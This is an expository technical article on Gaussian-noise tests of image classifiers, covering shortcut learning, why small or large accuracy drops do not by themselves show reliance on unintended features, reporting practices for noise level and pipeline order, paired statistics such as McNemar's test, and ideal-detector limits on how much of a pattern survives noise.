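# Gaussian noise as a test of whether image classifiers rely on unintended features

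## What the noise test is and the conclusion people draw from it

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". A common way to test one is to add random Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, to the test pictures and count how many more mistakes it makes. The result is directly relevant to how well the classifier will handle pictures from poor cameras. Many people also use it to judge whether the classifier depends on accidental properties of the pictures, concluding that it does if accuracy collapses under noise and that it doesn't if accuracy barely changes.

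### Classifiers and test accuracy

These classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks. Such a network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds strongly where the pixels under it match a certain pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, producing a map of where that pattern occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps and responds to combinations of patterns, and later layers repeat the process. The small network in *Brain Tumor Classification in MRI Images* (2026), for example, has two blocks with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, then two blocks with 128. After each block, a step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in every 2 × 2 square. The final layers turn the maps into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

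Training adjusts the numbers in the filters, which nobody sets by hand, until the predictions match the labels on a large set of example images. The labels don't indicate which part of each image they are based on.

Developers measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on images not used in training. They usually get these test images by splitting one collection at random, so the test images resemble the training images in every respect, including accidental ones. If nearly all the cows in the collection stand on pasture, then pasture predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the cow does, in both the training and the test images. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give an example of a classifier failing when the background changes: a commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows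 at the seashore its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow".

The same paper also gives stronger evidence than a few photographs. Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from the camera sites in its training data and 41% of pictures from other sites in the same region.

High test accuracy does not rule out this kind of dependence. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple, non-convolutional network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three do well on a test set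 with the same layout. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes.

*Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) reports a similar result. Two networks scored 98.4% and 98.2% on data like their training data, a difference well within chance, but 66.2% and 78.4% on a separate dataset. Networks with nearly equal test scores can therefore perform very differently on other data, though these results don't show which features were at fault.

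### Core features, unintended features and reliance

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it. For a cow, the horns and outline are core features and the pasture is a spurious one. "Unintended feature" is a plainer name for a spurious feature, meaning an image property that predicts the label in the data but is not part of what the label means.

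A survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, defines spurious correlations more exactly. In a task that maps input features to a target, only some of the features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other input feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. Some of these correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time on water. Others come from how someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. Which correlations are spurious also depends on the task. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious.

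A spurious correlation is therefore a property of the data, and a network trained on that data may or may not use it. Steinmann and colleagues say a model has a shortcut only when it bases its decisions on the spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but under Steinmann and colleagues' definition a model can have a shortcut that no test has yet revealed. People use the noise test in this situation.

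They want to know whether the model relies on a given feature. A model relies on a feature if its predictions change when someone changes that feature and keeps everything else the same. To find out whether a classifier relies on pasture, one would replace the grass with sand, leave the cow untouched, and check whether the classifier still predicts "cow".

### How the test works

Gaussian noise consists of random values, one for each pixel, from a normal distribution with mean zero. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the noisy image is

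x′ = clip(x + σz)

Here x is the original pixel value and z is a random number drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A higher noise level σ makes the noise stronger. The clip function changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1, so that x′ is still a valid pixel value. The *GaussianNoise* function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, defaults to σ = 0.1 with clipping. At that level, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 ends up between 0.4 and 0.6 about two-thirds of the time, and between 0.3 and 0.7 about 95% of the time.

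The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the clean test images minus the accuracy on the same images with noise, in percentage points. For instance, a brain-scan classifier in *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone* scored 99.2% on clean images and 98.4% with noise at σ = 0.1, a drop of 0.8 points.

In the whole-image noise test, the experimenter adds noise to every pixel and measures how much accuracy drops. The test requires only the trained model and a labelled test set, which is probably much of the reason it is popular.

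In the region noise test, the experimenter adds noise only inside a marked region, such as the object or the background, and compares how much the classifier's accuracy drops for each region. Singla and Feizi ran the test on photographs of everyday objects and animals. They expected a good model to lose little accuracy from noise in spurious regions and a lot from noise in core regions.

### The inference from a small drop

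The argument that a small drop in accuracy shows the model does not rely on shortcuts has four steps, each with its own premise.

1. Unintended features are faint and fragile. This has to be true of every unintended feature that the model could have learned from the data, not just of some.
2. Noise destroys faint, fragile patterns. The premise is that the chosen σ is high enough to destroy the particular patterns at issue.
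3. Accuracy hardly falls under noise. For this to count as evidence, a model that had lost a feature it was using would have to make more mistakes, with nothing else in the image to make up for the loss.
4. So the model was not using unintended features. This assumes that the model classifies clean images by the same features as noisy ones.

The conclusion follows if all the premises hold. The first problem is the premise that unintended features are faint. Geirhos and colleagues give it some support by pointing to shortcut features made of high-frequency patterns (very fine detail) that are almost invisible to the human eye. But the same passage also covers shortcuts that anyone can see, such as pasture that fills half the picture. In another of their examples, a pneumonia detector picked up on a clearly visible metal token that one hospital placed on its X-ray scans.

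There is even some reason to expect shortcuts to be prominent rather than faint. According to Steinmann and colleagues, models tend to rely on a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features, or when the relevant features predict the label less reliably than the shortcut does in the data at hand. Neither condition requires the shortcut to be faint, and a large, plain, constant feature would often meet both.

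The premise that nothing else makes up for the loss is easier to overlook. Suppose a classifier answers "cow" when a score exceeds 1.5. A clear outline of a cow adds 2 to the score, and a faint pattern in the grass adds 1. Noise that wipes out the pattern lowers the score from 3 to 2, which is still enough for "cow", so accuracy does not drop on a test set of clearly visible cows. If a fence hides half the cow, the outline adds only 1, and losing the pattern lowers the score from 2 to 1, which makes the answer wrong. The classifier therefore does rely on the pattern, but only in pictures that the test set did not contain.

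### The inference from a large drop

The reverse argument, from a large drop to a shortcut, also has four steps.

1. Accuracy falls steeply under noise. The premise is only that the fall is not an accident of a small test set or an unlucky draw of noise.
2. The core features are still there, since a person looking at the noisy image still recognises the object. This assumes that whatever remains visible to a person also remains usable for the network.
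3. So the noise destroyed something else that the model was using. This assumes that the errors come from lost information, and not from the noise acting as a strange new pattern in its own right, one that a network trained on clean images has never met.
4. What it destroyed was an unintended feature. Here the premise is that core features are never fragile.

That last premise looks weak wherever the object's own identifying marks are small. *A biologically structured hierarchical vision transformer-CNN framework for robust tomato leaf disease* reports that its convolutional network fell from 99.3% to 41.0% at σ = 0.05, and attributes the drop to strong reliance on local texture. A differently designed network lost only 1.5 points, which the paper takes as a sign that it does not depend on fine texture alone. Both inferences about texture may well be right, but the fine texture of a diseased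 leaf is plausibly part of the disease. A reader who concluded that the convolutional network had learned a shortcut would therefore be adding a premise that the paper does not supply.

The region test raises the same difficulty. Singla and Feizi count a large drop from noise on the object in the model's favour because they assume the noise damages core features, whereas the argument above depends on noise leaving those features intact. Both assumptions can be true at different noise levels (Singla and Feizi used σ = 0.25 in some of their examples), but we can't interpret a large drop until we know what the noise did to the object.

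Two much-cited papers connect noise with shortcuts, and each supports a different inference. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a standard set of degraded test images and suggested that future networks that do not rely on spurious cues could master it. If networks that do not rely on such cues are robust, then a large drop in accuracy means that a network relies on them, but a small drop does not show that it avoids them. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that a bit of noise can derail a network's predictions if it interacts with the shortcut features to which the network is sensitive. This supports inferring from a small drop that a network does not rely on shortcuts, but only for shortcuts that the noise disturbs, so a network that relies on pasture in the background could still pass.

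### Three questions and one accuracy figure

Part of the confusion comes from using a single accuracy figure to answer three different questions.

One question is whether the model tolerates sensor noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich include Gaussian noise among their degradations because it can appear in low light, and they measure average accuracy over such degradations. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* likewise adds noise to retinal scans to mimic the imperfections of medical imaging devices. The drop in accuracy measures this tolerance almost directly, provided the simulated noise resembles the real device's noise. However, *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines tumours in brain scans, treats noise and other artificial degradations as a controlled stand-in for differences in how scans are made, not as a replacement for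 testing on new groups of patients.

Another question is whether the model resists worst-case changes. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make the model err. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, and it is chosen to fit the model, whereas noise is drawn at random. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast the average accuracy over many draws of random degradations with the lowest accuracy that any change within a small size limit can produce. The average does not determine the lowest accuracy.

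The remaining question is whether the model uses the intended features. *Noise-Robust Wafer Map Defect Classification via CNN-ESN Hybrid Architecture* comes closest to using noise only to answer this question. Its images are maps of silicon wafers in which every pixel is either 0 or 1, so a real inspection could not produce Gaussian noise, and the paper explicitly uses it as an abstract probe of how stable the learned features are. But stable features are not necessarily the intended ones. Showing that a model relies on a feature requires changing that feature alone, and the term σz in the formula disturbs the cow and the pasture together.

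## How to run the test: noise level, repetition and statistics

Two experimenters can both report Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 and still have tested their networks under very different conditions. The value means little unless the reader also knows the pixel scale, when the experimenter added the noise to the image and how often they sampled it. The steps below are in the order an experimenter has to decide them, followed by the statistics.

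### Fix the pixel scale

Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 converts this to the scale from 0 to 1, so a σ of 0.1 on that scale equals 25.5 grey levels.

Most networks receive standardised pixels, meaning that the software has subtracted the average brightness of the training images and divided by their standard deviation. For ordinary photographs, a typical standard deviation is 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1. Noise of 0.1 added after the division therefore amounts to only 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.0225 on that scale, or less than 6 grey levels. To get a true σ of 0.1, the experimenter would have to add 0.1 / 0.225 = 0.44 at that point. The divisor varies between datasets. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) divides its images of handwritten characters by 0.5, so adding the noise after the division would halve it.

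Another common mistake is to confuse the standard deviation with the variance, which is its square. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) calls its noise setting the "variance" but describes it as the standard deviation. At a setting of 0.05, its networks classified about 18% of handwritten digits and 63% of small colour photographs correctly. The noise had a standard deviation of about 13 grey levels if 0.05 is the standard deviation, or 57 if it is the variance (σ = √0.05 = 0.22). A reader therefore can't tell whether the digit network failed under fairly light or heavy noise.

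### Fix where the noise enters

Cohen and Gilmore give a complete sequence of steps that is a good default: scaling the image to between 0 and 1, adding the noise, clipping, rounding to whole grey levels, and only then standardising as in training. This order puts the noise in the image before the network's own software processes it, as a real camera would.

Resizing an image after adding noise can greatly weaken the noise. If the software shrinks a picture by replacing each block of 4 × 4 pixels with its average, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √16 = 4, because each average combines 16 independent random values. Noise of σ = 0.1 then reaches the network as σ = 0.025. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, avoided this by adding noise after resizing the images to fit the network. Adding noise before resizing better imitates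 a grainy camera, while adding it afterwards gives more control over what the network receives. Either order is defensible as long as it is reported.

Clipping distorts the noise in dark and bright areas. For a black pixel and σ = 0.1, half of all draws are negative, and clipping sets them to 0. This makes the pixel brighter by 0.04 on average and reduces the standard deviation of its values from 0.1 to about 0.06. The effect matters for medical scans, where much of the image may be black, because noise with a mean of zero then turns the background slightly grey.

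Rounding pixel values when saving the image hardly matters at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.001 it would return about 95% of pixels to their original grey level. An experimenter who tests very faint noise should check that the saved file still contains it.

JPEG compression can matter far more than either. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, a standard set of degraded images, from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They released it as lightly compressed JPEG files, so each noisy image also carries faint traces of compression. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network they had trained on noisy photographs. At the strongest Gaussian noise level, it classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but 10% when they used the released files. People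 can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Most of the apparent benefit of noise training disappeared when the images were saved as JPEG files. Averaged over all five noise levels, the noise-trained network scored 67.5% on images held in memory, against 40.3% for an ordinary network, a lead of 27 points. On the JPEG files it scored 40.3% against 36.6%, a lead of less than 4 points.

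However, the instructions for the benchmark's code, copied on Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend the released files so that every laboratory tests on identical images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats noise added in memory and noise saved to disk as separate tests. For a new test set, fixed random numbers and a lossless format such as PNG give identical images without lossy compression.

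### Choose a range of noise levels

ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of degradation in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 altered versions of each photograph. Its Gaussian levels are a useful reference because many papers use them. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) lists their standard deviations, and the noise generated for that paper at those settings matched the benchmark's. The conversions in the last two columns are simple arithmetic.

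| ImageNet-C level | σ (scale 0 to 1) | Grey levels of 255 | Equivalent after standardising by 0.225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30.6 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45.9 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66.3 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 96.9 | 1.69 |

The σ of 0.1 common in medical imaging papers lies between the two weakest levels. At the strongest level, clipping turns nearly a fifth of mid-grey pixels pure black or pure white.

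These levels are hard for networks trained only on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that AlexNet, their 2012 baseline network, misclassified 43.5% of clean images and 88.6% of noisy ones, averaged over the five Gaussian levels. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, misclassified 23.9% of clean images and, by their figures, about 71% of noisy ones. ResNet-50 is better on noisy images, but its accuracy drops slightly more, by about 47 points compared with 45 for AlexNet, because it had more accuracy to lose. Showing this requires reporting both the drop and the noisy accuracy.

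Noise levels need to be reported as numbers because labels such as "moderate" are ambiguous. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls σ = 0.1 mild, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong. Its "moderate" noise is above ImageNet-C's fourth level, and its "strong" noise is well above the fifth.

A sensible set of levels starts at σ = 0, includes a few values below 0.08, and continues until accuracy collapses. Cohen and Gilmore use nine levels, starting with ImageNet-C's five and ending near pure noise. The highest levels show that the noise is reaching the network and where accuracy bottoms out, but they aren't meant as a fair test of the model. If accuracy doesn't fall at any level, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the code.

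### Check that people can still read the noisiest images

If noise hides the object, errors can't show whether a classifier relies on shortcuts, because even a perfect classifier would fail. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representations, leaves out ImageNet-C's fifth severity level because the degradation often obscures the object.

Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, made this check a formal part of their procedure. They tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words, but the same controls work for a classifier. They used 680 computer-drawn scenes from 34 types of task, such as reading a gauge or judging whether a stack of blocks would tip over. They added noise with standard deviations of 15, 25 and 40 grey levels (σ = 0.06, 0.10 and 0.16 on a 0–1 scale).

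Before querying any model, they made a strip for each of the 34 task types, showing one scene clean and at all three noise levels. They then labelled each of the 136 combinations (34 task types × 4 versions of the scene) as readable if a person could still recover the information that the question asked for, and unreadable otherwise. The test program would halt at any unlabelled combination and skip any unreadable one. They judged all 136 readable.

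This check was fairly lenient because the inspectors reviewed only one scene per type of task and could see the clean version beside the noisy one, which makes faint detail easier to find. A stricter check would be to show only the noisy images to people who have never seen the originals, ask them for the label, and report their accuracy at each noise level.

Jawaid and colleagues also derived the random number generator's starting value, or seed, from each picture's file name, so anyone can recreate the same noise on another machine. They restarted the generator from that seed at every noise level, so each picture kept the same noise pattern and only its strength changed. Differences in results between levels therefore could not come from a change in pattern.

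With these controls in place, the ten models scored 0.1 to 6.1 points lower with the strongest noise than on clean images. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rose from 64.1% to 65.5% at the weakest noise level. Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating such small differences as a precise measure of robustness, and that caution seems right.

They added the same random number to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which produces grey grain. Many programs draw a separate number for each colour, so results at the same σ may not be comparable. Averaging the three colours reduces separate noise of σ = 0.1 to 0.1 / √3 = 0.058 but leaves shared noise at 0.1, so shared noise disturbs brightness more. Rodner and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Of the Gaussian types they tried, noise on brightness alone did the most damage, and separate noise on the three colours did slightly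 less. At 16 grey levels (σ = 0.06), brightness noise cut AlexNet's accuracy on flower photographs from 87.0% to 43.6%.

### Repeat the draws

Using a fixed noise pattern for each image makes a result repeatable, but the result still depends on a single random draw. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test images are so close to a decision boundary that the network classifies each correctly in only half of all draws. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of about √(50 × 0.25) = 3.5 images, or 0.35 percentage points. Averaging ten draws reduces this to about 0.1 points. Ford and colleagues ran ten trials for each point on their noise curves and showed the standard deviation as error bars, while *SwordBench* uses five seeds. Either number is enough for most purposes.

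More noise draws don't make the test set larger, though. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 95%, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of 0.7 points, and drawing the noise ten times per image doesn't reduce it. It would be a mistake to treat ten noisy copies of 1,000 images as 10,000 independent images.

When comparing several networks, the experimenter should give them all the same noisy images, as Cohen and Gilmore do. A claim about a type of network, rather than one trained copy, also requires testing several copies trained from different random starting points.

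### Record whether training used noise

Training on noisy images can greatly reduce the accuracy drop, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how the classifier was trained. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on any of the degradations in their benchmark, and they discourage such training.

The record of whether a network was trained with noise should include the range of σ, because a yes or no is not quite enough. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ for their training images each time, anywhere between 0 and an upper limit (0.4 for some of their networks), and a network trained with a limit of 0.05 would be very different. The record should also cover any earlier training by someone else, since many developers start from a network they downloaded. Some training methods amount to noise augmentation but have other names. Rodner and colleagues,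 for example, set a random tenth of the input values to zero during training and describe this as equivalent to adding noise to the images.

### Test the accuracy drop

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 test images when they are clean and 940 when they are noisy. Its accuracy has fallen from 95.0% to 94.0%, but the drop might be due to chance.

One tempting method treats the two figures as if they came from two separate sets of 1,000 images. That gives a p-value of about 0.33, so the fall looks like nothing. But the images are the same ones in both conditions, and this method throws that information away. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses it. The test ignores every image that the network gets right both times or wrong both times. It uses only the number of newly wrong images, b, and the number of newly right images, c:

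statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If noise were as likely to turn a right answer wrong as to turn a wrong answer right, b and c would be about equal and the statistic would usually be small. The p-value, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, is the probability, under that assumption, of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. Many combinations of b and c could produce the fall of ten correct images, and the p-value depends on which one occurred.

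| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Newly wrong (b) | 30 | 12 |
| Newly right (c) | 20 | 2 |
| Net loss | 10 images | 10 images |
| Statistic | 100 / 50 = 2.0 | 100 / 14 = 7.1 |
| p-value | about 0.16 | about 0.008 |
| 95% interval for the accuracy drop | −0.4 to 2.4 points | 0.3 to 1.7 points |

The fall could easily be due to chance in case A, but probably isn't in case B. Case B has so few changed images that an exact binomial calculation is safer than the chi-squared approximation. The exact calculation gives p = 0.013, which leads to the same conclusion.

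The interval is often more useful than the p-value. In case A, the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain in accuracy to a loss of 2.4 points, so "no significant drop" is weak evidence that noise does no harm. The opposite problem arises with very large test sets, where even a trivial drop is statistically significant.

The formula applies to one draw at one noise level. With ten draws, the experimenter can take each image's clean result (1 or 0), subtract the share of draws in which the network was right, and average these differences across images. To get an interval by bootstrapping, a program picks 1,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculates the average, and repeats the process a few thousand times. Jawaid and colleagues likewise resample whole images within each type of task. With several noise levels, it is best to choose the main one in advance,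 since testing nine levels gives nine chances of a fluke.

### Count changed predictions as well as errors

The drop in accuracy is less convincing in case A, but noise changed more of the network's answers there. Fifty images went from right to wrong or back, against 14 in case B. That count may be more relevant to someone who wants to know whether noise disturbs what the network uses. It is an undercount of the changed answers if some images went from one wrong label to another, because those changes don't affect accuracy.

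Rodner and colleagues showed in 2016 that accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change. Using photographs of 200 bird species, they measured both accuracy and the probability that a change to the image alters the predicted label. Their clearest example came from mirroring the photographs left to right. AlexNet's accuracy stayed at 62.56%, but 14.05% of its predictions changed, because the errors it gained and lost cancelled out. They also concluded that even a small amount of noise changes a large portion of predictions.

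Hendrycks and Dietterich later measured this. For a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, they made sequences of more than 30 images, each a clean photograph followed by copies with Gaussian noise too faint to trouble a person. AlexNet classified 23.65% of the noisy copies differently from the clean photograph. The rate for ResNet-50, the better network, was 59% of that, or about 14%.

Overall accuracy also averages over classes. If a test set has ten classes of 100 images, a net loss of ten correct answers could mean one fewer in each class or ten fewer in a single class. The second pattern would suggest that the network recognised that class by something the noise destroyed. Noise can also make a network predict one class more often, which raises accuracy for that class while lowering it for the others. Listing how often the network predicts each class, with and without noise, shows this shift.

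Confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label, can reveal changes that have not yet caused errors. In the earlier cow example, losing the pattern in the grass lowered the confidence score but not the accuracy. High confidence on a clean image does not guarantee stability. When Rodner and colleagues added noise of a single grey level, the images with the largest shifts in score were ones that the network had classified confidently when clean. It is safer to compare confidence between clean and noisy images for the same network than between networks, because one network's 0.9 may be right far more often than another's. Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted probabilities out of their measures for that reason.

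### What a report must state

- The noise level as a standard deviation, the pixel scale, and the mean and deviation used for standardising.
- The order of resizing, adding noise, clipping, rounding and standardising, with the image size at the moment when the noise entered and the file format of any saved images.
- Whether the three colours received separate noise or the same noise.
- If the noise covered only part of each image, which part, and how the experimenter marked it.
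- The accuracy at every noise level, including zero, and not only an average.
- How people checked that the images were still readable, and which levels the experimenter left out as a result.
- The number of draws, how the experimenter set the seeds, and whether all networks received the same noisy images.
- Whether training at any stage used noise or something equivalent, and over what range of σ.
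- The number of test images in each class, and the accuracy of always giving the commonest label. A network that starts close to that figure has little accuracy to lose.
- The numbers of newly wrong and newly right images, the number that went from one wrong label to another, and an interval for the accuracy drop.
- Accuracy for each class, and the change in confidence between clean and noisy images.

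## Which image features noise removes and which it leaves

Noise added to the whole image is equally strong at every pixel, but it damages some features more than others. A large, faint patch can survive noise that hides a small, sharp line, because survival depends on the total change a feature makes across all its pixels, compared with the noise level. It doesn't depend on whether the feature belongs to the object.

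### How detectable a pattern remains in noise

Suppose a detector is used to test whether a greyscale image contains a certain pattern. It is given the exact pattern, the position it would occupy, and the background without it. Subtracting the background leaves either noise alone or the pattern plus noise. Let s be the list of amounts by which the pattern changes each pixel. The noise is white, meaning that every pixel gets an independent random value with the same standard deviation σ. The calculation ignores clipping.

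In Gaussian noise, the best possible detector for a pattern s computes a weighted sum of the pixels and classifies the pattern as present if the sum exceeds a threshold, as Abbey and Eckstein (2014) explain in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*. If the noise is also white, the best weight for each pixel is the matching value in s.

1. Without the pattern, the sum is 0 on average. With the pattern, the average is s₁² + s₂² + …, the sum of the squared changes. This is ‖s‖², where ‖s‖ is the overall strength of the pattern.
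2. The noise makes the sum vary around its average. Each pixel contributes a random value with standard deviation σ times the size of its weight. Because the values are independent, their variances add up to σ²‖s‖², which gives a standard deviation of σ‖s‖.
3. The gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

d′ = ‖s‖² / (σ‖s‖) = ‖s‖ / σ

If the pattern is present in half of the images, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The detector then errs with probability Φ(−d′/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a random value from the standard normal distribution is below z. The error rate is 50% when d′ is 0, the same as guessing, 16% when d′ is 2, and 2.3% when d′ is 4.

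A pattern that changes n pixels by the same amount c has strength c√n. In a hypothetical set of X-rays, one hospital's scanner leaves a square of 32 × 32 pixels too bright by 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, which is hard to see. The classifier should sort the X-rays by whether they show a hairline fracture, a line of 20 pixels that differs from the surrounding bone by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The noise level is σ = 0.1.

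| | Faint patch (unintended) | Hairline fracture (core) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1,024 | 20 |
| Change per pixel | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Strength ‖s‖ | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| d′ | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Error of the best detector | about 0.07% | about 13% |

The noise leaves the unintended feature (the patch) almost intact and makes the core feature (the fracture) unreliable. Each pixel of the fracture stands out more than each pixel of the patch, but the patch has 51 times as many pixels. At the same contrast, the fracture would have to be 164 pixels long to be as detectable as the patch. The noise level would have to rise to about 0.29 to make the patch as hard to detect as the fracture is at 0.1.

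### Why an ordinary network does worse than this bound

The formula gives an upper limit on what any detector could achieve, and an ordinary classifier lacks most of the knowledge it assumes.

A classifier usually isn't given the pattern's location. If the fracture could be in any of 1,000 separate places, noise alone would produce a response as strong as the fracture's average in about 13 of the empty ones. For the patch, the expected number of such false alarms is close to zero. Not having the location therefore hurts detection of the fracture, which was already the weaker pattern, more than detection of the patch.

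A classifier also has to handle an unknown background. *Effects of target-amplitude and background-contrast uncertainty predicted by a normalized template-matching observer* points out that the contrast of the background and that of the target are difficult to separate in natural images. The patch in the example is easy to detect only if its surroundings are predictable, as in the blank margin of an X-ray. In a photograph of a lawn, ordinary differences in brightness between lawns could hide a change of 0.02, even without added noise.

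Reith and Wandell (2019) measured how close a network can come to the bound in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*. They simulated a camera whose only noise was the random variation in the number of photons reaching each pixel. At their average of about 300 photons per pixel, this noise is close to Gaussian. For each pattern and contrast, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on 300,000 noisy images to decide whether the pattern was present. They compared the network's sensitivity, defined as 1 divided by the contrast needed to reach a d′ of 1.5, with that of the ideal detector.

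The network nearly matched the ideal detector on simple patterns. Its sensitivity was about 3% lower for striped gratings and 6% lower for faces. For disks, sensitivity grew roughly with the square root of the area, as c√n predicts. When a small target could appear in any of 16 places, both the network and the ideal detector became about half as sensitive.

With irregular textures, by contrast, the network was about 2.5 to 3 times less sensitive than the ideal detector. Reith and Wandell also took a grating and shuffled its pixels into a fixed random order. Shuffling doesn't change ‖s‖, so the ideal detector did just as well, but the network's sensitivity was 70% below the ideal. They suggest that a convolutional network can summarise a repeating pattern with its small, reused filters but can't do this for an irregular one. Under the same noise, a network can therefore be worse at detecting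 one of two equally strong patterns, even though an ideal detector would detect both equally well.

These networks also had a large advantage over ordinary classifiers, because they were trained on the same noise and had only one pattern to detect. Training on clean photographs does not favor weights that average the noise away.

People fall short of the bound too. Abbey and Eckstein asked five people to detect a small blurred spot at a marked location in four kinds of noise. Their efficiency, the squared ratio of the contrast the ideal detector needs to the contrast the person needs, ranged from 35% to 59%. At 35%, a person needs about 1.7 times the ideal detector's contrast. People did worst in white noise. A network may still be able to use a feature that people can no longer see in a noisy image.

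### Coarse and fine detail

Researchers often describe the effect of noise in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths. Broad stripes have low frequencies and make up large shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while narrow stripes have high frequencies and make up fine texture and sharp edges. The power at a frequency is the squared strength of its waves.

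White noise has the same average power at every frequency because its pixel values are independent. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies. Abbey and Eckstein note that researchers often model this power as falling with roughly the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves a quarter of the power. Above a certain frequency, the noise is therefore stronger than the image, which is why fine detail usually disappears first. Doubling σ quadruples the noise power and, under this model, halves the frequency at which the noise overtakes the image, so details have to be about twice as large to stand out.

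However, fine detail is fragile only because it is usually weak. A pattern's ‖s‖² is the same whether it is calculated from the squared pixel changes or from the squared strengths of the pattern's waves (given the usual scaling). A 32 × 32 checkerboard whose pixels are alternately 0.02 brighter and 0.02 darker is as strong as the patch in the X-ray example, and the ideal detector finds it just as easily. If a scanner or software left a checkerboard of only one grey level up and down across a 224 × 224 image, its d′ at σ = 0.1 would be 8.8, which is a direct counterexample to the premise that noise destroys faint patterns. Natural images also have little high-frequency power that could mask such a checkerboard. A convolutional network could probably learn to use it, since Reith and Wandell's network came close to the ideal detector even for the finest gratings that their sensor could record.

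In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used frequency to explain why training on noisy images, or noise augmentation, makes networks better at handling some degradations and worse at handling others. They compared three networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. One was trained normally, one with noise augmentation with σ between 0 and 0.1, and one with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors.

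Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, each with the same total strength, equivalent to a typical change of 0.125 per pixel in each colour. For each frequency, they measured the error rate over 1,000 images. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. In a further test, they confined random noise to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

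The same trade-off appeared with more realistic degradations. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary and noise-trained networks, averaged over five severity levels for each degradation.

| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Shot noise (random photon counts) | 67.7% | 92.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% |
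| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% |

Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has a much larger share of its power at high frequencies than natural images do. Yin and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation makes a network ignore high-frequency information and use more low-frequency information. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where noise augmentation with σ up to 0.4 raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

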